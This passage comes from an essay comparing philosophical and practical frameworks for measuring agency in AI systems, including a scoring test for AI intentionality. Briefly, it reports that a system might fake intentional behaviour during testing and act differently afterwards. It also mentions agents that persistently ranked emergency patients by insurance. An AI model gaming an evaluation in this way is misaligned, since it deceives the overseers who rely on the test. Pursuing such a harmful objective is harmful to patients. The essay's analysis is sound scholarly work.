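Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Peter Railton propose a similar profile in *Agency in Humans and AI*, with seven capacities:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do
2. having goals, and using its resources to pursue them
3. working out the expected value of each available action
4. choosing and starting an action on that basis
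5. planning over time and monitoring itself
6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
7. autonomy, which means doing all of this more or less without outside control

They reserve self-reflection, emotion and self-regulation by norms for more sophisticated agents.

Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner are agents, provided that nobody forgets how limited their agency is. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but only because the current carried it. The vacuum cleaner learns a map by wandering around a room, starts up from time to time to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly.

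Chai and Railton also list limits on present AI systems. People still set most of the goals. A passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, or an engineer tells a coding agent what to build, and the system is free to form subgoals and carry out plans. They consider this a fact about current machines rather than a requirement of agency, since animals and people revise their final goals as well as their plans.

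They think that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, and so only simulate personality traits such as supportiveness, in a "shallow, behavioral way." "Shallow" is a little strong, since the emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could change what the model did. But those patterns mostly followed the text the model was producing, which fits a simulated trait better than a lasting one.

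### A score for intentions

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) present the Functional Intentionality Test, which turns a system's profile into a number. The test is for regulators and companies deciding how closely to supervise a system. It has five dimensions: *purpose* (keeping to a stable objective), *foresight* (anticipating consequences), *volition* (starting actions nobody asked for), *temporal commitment* (continuing through delays and interruptions) and *coherence* (choosing means that fit the ends, and giving explanations that fit the actions).

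An evaluator gives the system tasks, some with distractions or interruptions, and scores each dimension from 0 to 4. For purpose, a system that merely reacts gets 0, one that keeps a goal over a short stretch gets 2, and one whose goals survive from one context to another gets 4. The overall score is a plain average:

score = (purpose + foresight + volition + temporal commitment + coherence) / 5

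| Score | Intentionality level |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 |
| 1 to just under 2 | 1 |
| 2 to just under 3 | 2 |
| 3 to just under 3.6 | 3 |
| 3.6 or more | 4 |

Suppose an evaluator scores the coding agent 3, 2, 2, 2 and 3 on the five dimensions. The average is 2.4, which puts the agent at level 2. If a colleague scores three of the dimensions one point higher, the average is 3.0 and the agent reaches level 3. Agreement between evaluators therefore matters a great deal, and Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has checked it. They also warn that a system might fake intentional behaviour during the test and behave differently afterwards.

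The paper reports no results for any named model. Its only score, about 3.0, is for an imaginary program that drafts contracts for a lawyer, used to illustrate the arithmetic.

The scoring rules also need work. The foresight levels describe how far ahead a system predicts, but hardly cover whether the predictions affect its choices. Qian and colleagues' agents had access to accurate forecasts and often did no better with them than without them. The top level of volition requires "self-directed agency", which is awkward because the test is meant to help explain what agency-like behaviour consists of.

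### Four cases compared

The table below rates four cases on Dung's dimensions. The ratings follow his definitions, but he did not assign them. The smoker represents the adult human. A question mark means the rating is uncertain.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Robot vacuum | Coding agent | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None or minimal (?): it maintains a temperature, but "it wants 20 degrees" predicts no more than a description of the switch | Minimal: it keeps the dust down and finds its way round chairs | At least minimal: it tries another repair when one fails. High (?): nobody has tested whether its forecasts decide its edits | High: he avoids a second beer because it would lead to a cigarette |
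| Autonomy | None or minimal (?): it starts the heating unprompted, which counts only if it has a goal | Minimal: it starts itself and learns the room, but never acquires a new goal | None or minimal (?): it waits for a request, then works without guidance and relies heavily on learning | High: nobody has to start him, and he has taken up new goals all his life |
| Efficacy | None or high (?): it turns on the heating without help, which again counts only if it has a goal | High: it removes the dust itself | Low to high (?): it edits only digital files, but they determine what customers pay | High: he throws out the cigarettes himself |
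| Planning | None: it responds only to the present temperature | None or minimal (?): it can plot a route, but its designers probably built in the method | At least minimal: it uses one repair to find out what to try next. How far ahead it plans is uncertain (?) | High: he goes without now so that he can see his grandchildren grow up |
| Acting for reasons | None: it has no beliefs to reflect on | None: it has a map but can't question what it is doing | None or some (?): it revises its diagnosis, but nobody has shown that it examines its reasons as reasons | High: he asks whether "one won't hurt" is a good reason and rejects it |

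The thermostat's rating depends almost entirely on whether holding a temperature counts as a goal. If it does, the thermostat's efficacy rises from none to high, because Dung's scale measures how little help a system needs rather than how much it achieves.

The coding agent does poorly at the minimal level of autonomy, because somebody has to prompt it, but well on part of the high level, because much of its behaviour comes from learning. If the programmer set her computer to start the agent every morning to look for failing tests, it would begin work much as the vacuum cleaner does. That one line of scheduling code would raise its autonomy score without making it better at pursuing a goal. Treating self-starting and learning as separate dimensions would be more informative.

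### Whether a profile answers the question

A critic can object that a profile doesn't answer the original question of whether a program has agency. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, objects that existing profiles don't address which type of agency a system has, such as moral or legal agency. A court needs to know this before it can decide who owes damages, and a high score for planning doesn't establish it.

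Dung has a partial reply, because his account does give a yes-or-no answer. It counts anything with minimal goal-directedness as an agent, including the coding agent. But it also counts a bacterium as one, so the answer is of little use to anyone asking about agency in the psychologists' sense.

He also argues that his account stays faithful to established usage, since researchers had already connected each of the five dimensions with agency. He allows two readings of the account. On the first, it describes what agency really is, and its usefulness is evidence that it is true. On the second, it is only a useful way to compare systems and doesn't have to match any independent fact.

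The second reading is easier to defend, but accepting it means granting much of the critic's position. Dung assumes from the start that artificial agents are possible, on the grounds that an account that excluded them couldn't explain how AI systems differ in agency. Someone who thinks agency requires life could keep Dung's whole chart, change its heading from "agency" to "control", and still describe the same differences between the vacuum cleaner and the coding agent.

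At a May 2026 symposium summarised in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal agency from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds the ability to revise these in the light of reasons. He recommended asking about whichever capacity matters to the question at hand, instead of whether a system is "really" an agent. This works well for questions such as how closely to supervise a program. It works less well for a psychologist who wants to know whether findings about human agents apply to language-model agents, because she doesn't yet know which capacity those findings depend on.

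Some critics object to the entries themselves. Anandi Hattiangadi, another philosopher at the symposium, argued that language models reproduce patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares such a system to a recording of a witness, which can contain the same words as the testimony but has no duty to tell the truth. On this view, a profile based on behaviour measures how closely a model imitates an agent, not how much agency it has.

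Unlike a recording, a language model can answer a new question in cross-examination. The paper replies that the model's resemblance to an agent breaks down in unfamiliar situations, under hostile pressure and when objectives conflict. These are good tests, but how often a system fails them is a matter of degree, and newer models kept to their goals under pressure that had made older ones drift. If such failures became rare, the critic would have to argue from the system's design alone.

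### Overlapping dimensions and missing weights

The Functional Intentionality Test can count the same tendency twice. A system gets a high score for purpose if it keeps its goal despite distractions, and for temporal commitment if it keeps to its plans despite disturbances. This persistence isn't always good. The agents that kept ranking emergency patients by insurance would probably have scored well on both.

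Chai and Railton acknowledge that their seven capacities overlap. They define expectation as a combination of representation and goals, and autonomy as the independent exercise of the other six. They regard these connections as a strength, because the capacities work together as a "functional kind" that allows a system to pursue a goal as circumstances change. This would explain why the word "agency" covers all seven. It is a good defence of grouping the capacities, but it doesn't justify adding up a system's scores on them.

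In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) goes further and denies that agency is a sum of components. A system can have a memory, tools and a planner and still fail to use them at the right moment. If a profile rated the coding agent's forecasts and edits separately, the agent could score high on both, and readers still couldn't tell whether the forecasts guided the edits.

Dung avoids the arithmetic by saying that one system has higher agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. So the smoker has higher agency than the vacuum cleaner. But if the coding agent starts only when prompted, neither it nor the vacuum cleaner ranks above the other, because the cleaner starts itself and the coding agent is better at planning. This rule doesn't produce a complete ranking, but there may not be one, just as there is no overall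 ranking between a sprinter and a weightlifter.

People can always agree on weights for a practical purpose. The decathlon, for example, uses scoring tables to combine ten events. At the 1984 Olympics, Daley Thompson's score did not exceed Jürgen Hingsen's world record, but under new tables introduced the following year, the same performance was worth more than Hingsen's. An average score for intentions would also depend on its weights, and even equal weights need a justification. An average can also hide what a regulator most needs to see. A system with scores of 4, 4, 0, 4 and 3 gets the same average as one with five 3s, although the first never starts anything unasked. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend looking at the separate scores, for example so that developers can shorten the memory of a system that is too persistent.

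Researchers also disagree about which dimensions of agency to list. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality to compare systems such as Waymo's driverless cars and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Every list includes goals in some form, but only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality a separate dimension. A program that plays Go superbly and does nothing else would look more impressive on Dung's list than on theirs. Defenders of these lists can reply that regulators and psychologists need different ones. That reply is reasonable if a profile is a tool for comparison, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks one of the lists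 describes the nature of agency.

### Degrees above a threshold

Agency might have a necessary condition, so that a system lacking it would not be an agent to any degree, however well it met the other criteria. The most likely candidates are having something at stake and having a self that continues over time.

Two speakers at Facal's symposium started from nearly the same three enactivist conditions for agency (individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry) but reached opposite conclusions. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, found rudimentary versions of all three in programs that learn from rewards, and concluded that agency comes in degrees. Xabier Barandiaran still thought that current AI systems fail the conditions, and suggested calling them intelligence without agency.

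They agree on many of the facts, including that designers choose the rewards, but disagree about whether such a reward matters to the program slightly or not at all. A profile can't settle this, because someone has to decide what gets the lowest score before scoring begins.

Even those who think agency comes in degrees disagree about whether it requires a continuing self. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, denies that agency is all-or-nothing and places current language models in the middle of a spectrum. But she also says that a *real* digital agent needs a stable identity, with a memory that carries its beliefs and intentions forward. Chai and Railton point out that corporations have no unified psyche, yet they pursue goals, outlive their members and pay fines. This is a good argument for regulating AI agents in a similar way, but a weaker one about psychology, because the people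 in a corporation do the planning, and they have selves.

Amnesia is better evidence that continuity comes in degrees. After a brain infection in 1985, the English musician Clive Wearing could remember new events for less than a minute, but he could still play a piece on the piano. He couldn't have planned a concert for the following week. Losing most of his continuity limited what he could intend without ending his agency. But he kept his skills and character from before the illness, so his case doesn't show that an agent could exist without any continuing self.

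An account of agency can set a threshold and still allow degrees above it. Dung sets the threshold at minimal goal-directedness. Dias Ferreira requires five elements: perception, intent, a judgement of what matters in the situation, limits on what the system may do, and feedback. A system that lacks any one of them isn't an agent, however capable it is, but agency varies by degree among systems that have all five. He describes a coding agent that completes a task for a developer as an example of *delegated* agency, in which the agent acts under someone else's authority. His account is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence that a particular coding agent meets the minimum. An enactivist could also accept a threshold with degrees above it, give squirrels and people different profiles of agency, and put every current program below the threshold.

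### Bandura's functions in a profile

Forethought fits these profiles best. It corresponds roughly to Dung's planning combined with high goal-directedness, and to Chai and Railton's expectation and decision-making, since all of these concern choosing an action for its results. Bandura's intentionality fits only in part, because Dung's planning covers forming a plan but neither profile has a dimension for the commitment to carry it out. The Functional Intentionality Test comes closer because it includes temporal commitment, although an agent could score highly on this simply because its scaffold kept repeating the goal.

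Dung's account has no separate dimension for self-reactiveness. Chai and Railton include self-monitoring and learning, but they describe learning as revising one's expectations, whereas Bandura was interested in people who correct their conduct. Suppose the novelist who wants to write 1,000 words a day keeps writing 600 and comes to expect 600. She has learned from the discrepancy in Chai and Railton's sense, but she hasn't regulated herself.

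Dung's "acting for reasons" covers part of self-reflectiveness, since it can involve examining and rejecting one's own reasons. None of the three schemes treats judging one's own abilities separately, so they leave out self-efficacy, the belief that Bandura considered most important. Dung's "efficacy" refers to influence, and a person can have great influence without confidence in their abilities. The schemes also leave out satisfaction and self-reproach, although Chai and Railton mention emotion among the further capacities of sophisticated agents.

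Dung's efficacy in turn measures how much an agent can do without help, which Bandura's four functions don't measure. In 1995 a stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed. He composed a memoir in his head and dictated it by blinking his left eye while an assistant read out the alphabet. Dung accepts that people in this condition are agents, but counts their agency as diminished because they can do so little unaided. Bauby nevertheless formed a plan, foresaw how the sentences would read, revised them and kept going for months. By Bandura's four functions, he was as much an agent as the assistant who wrote the words down.
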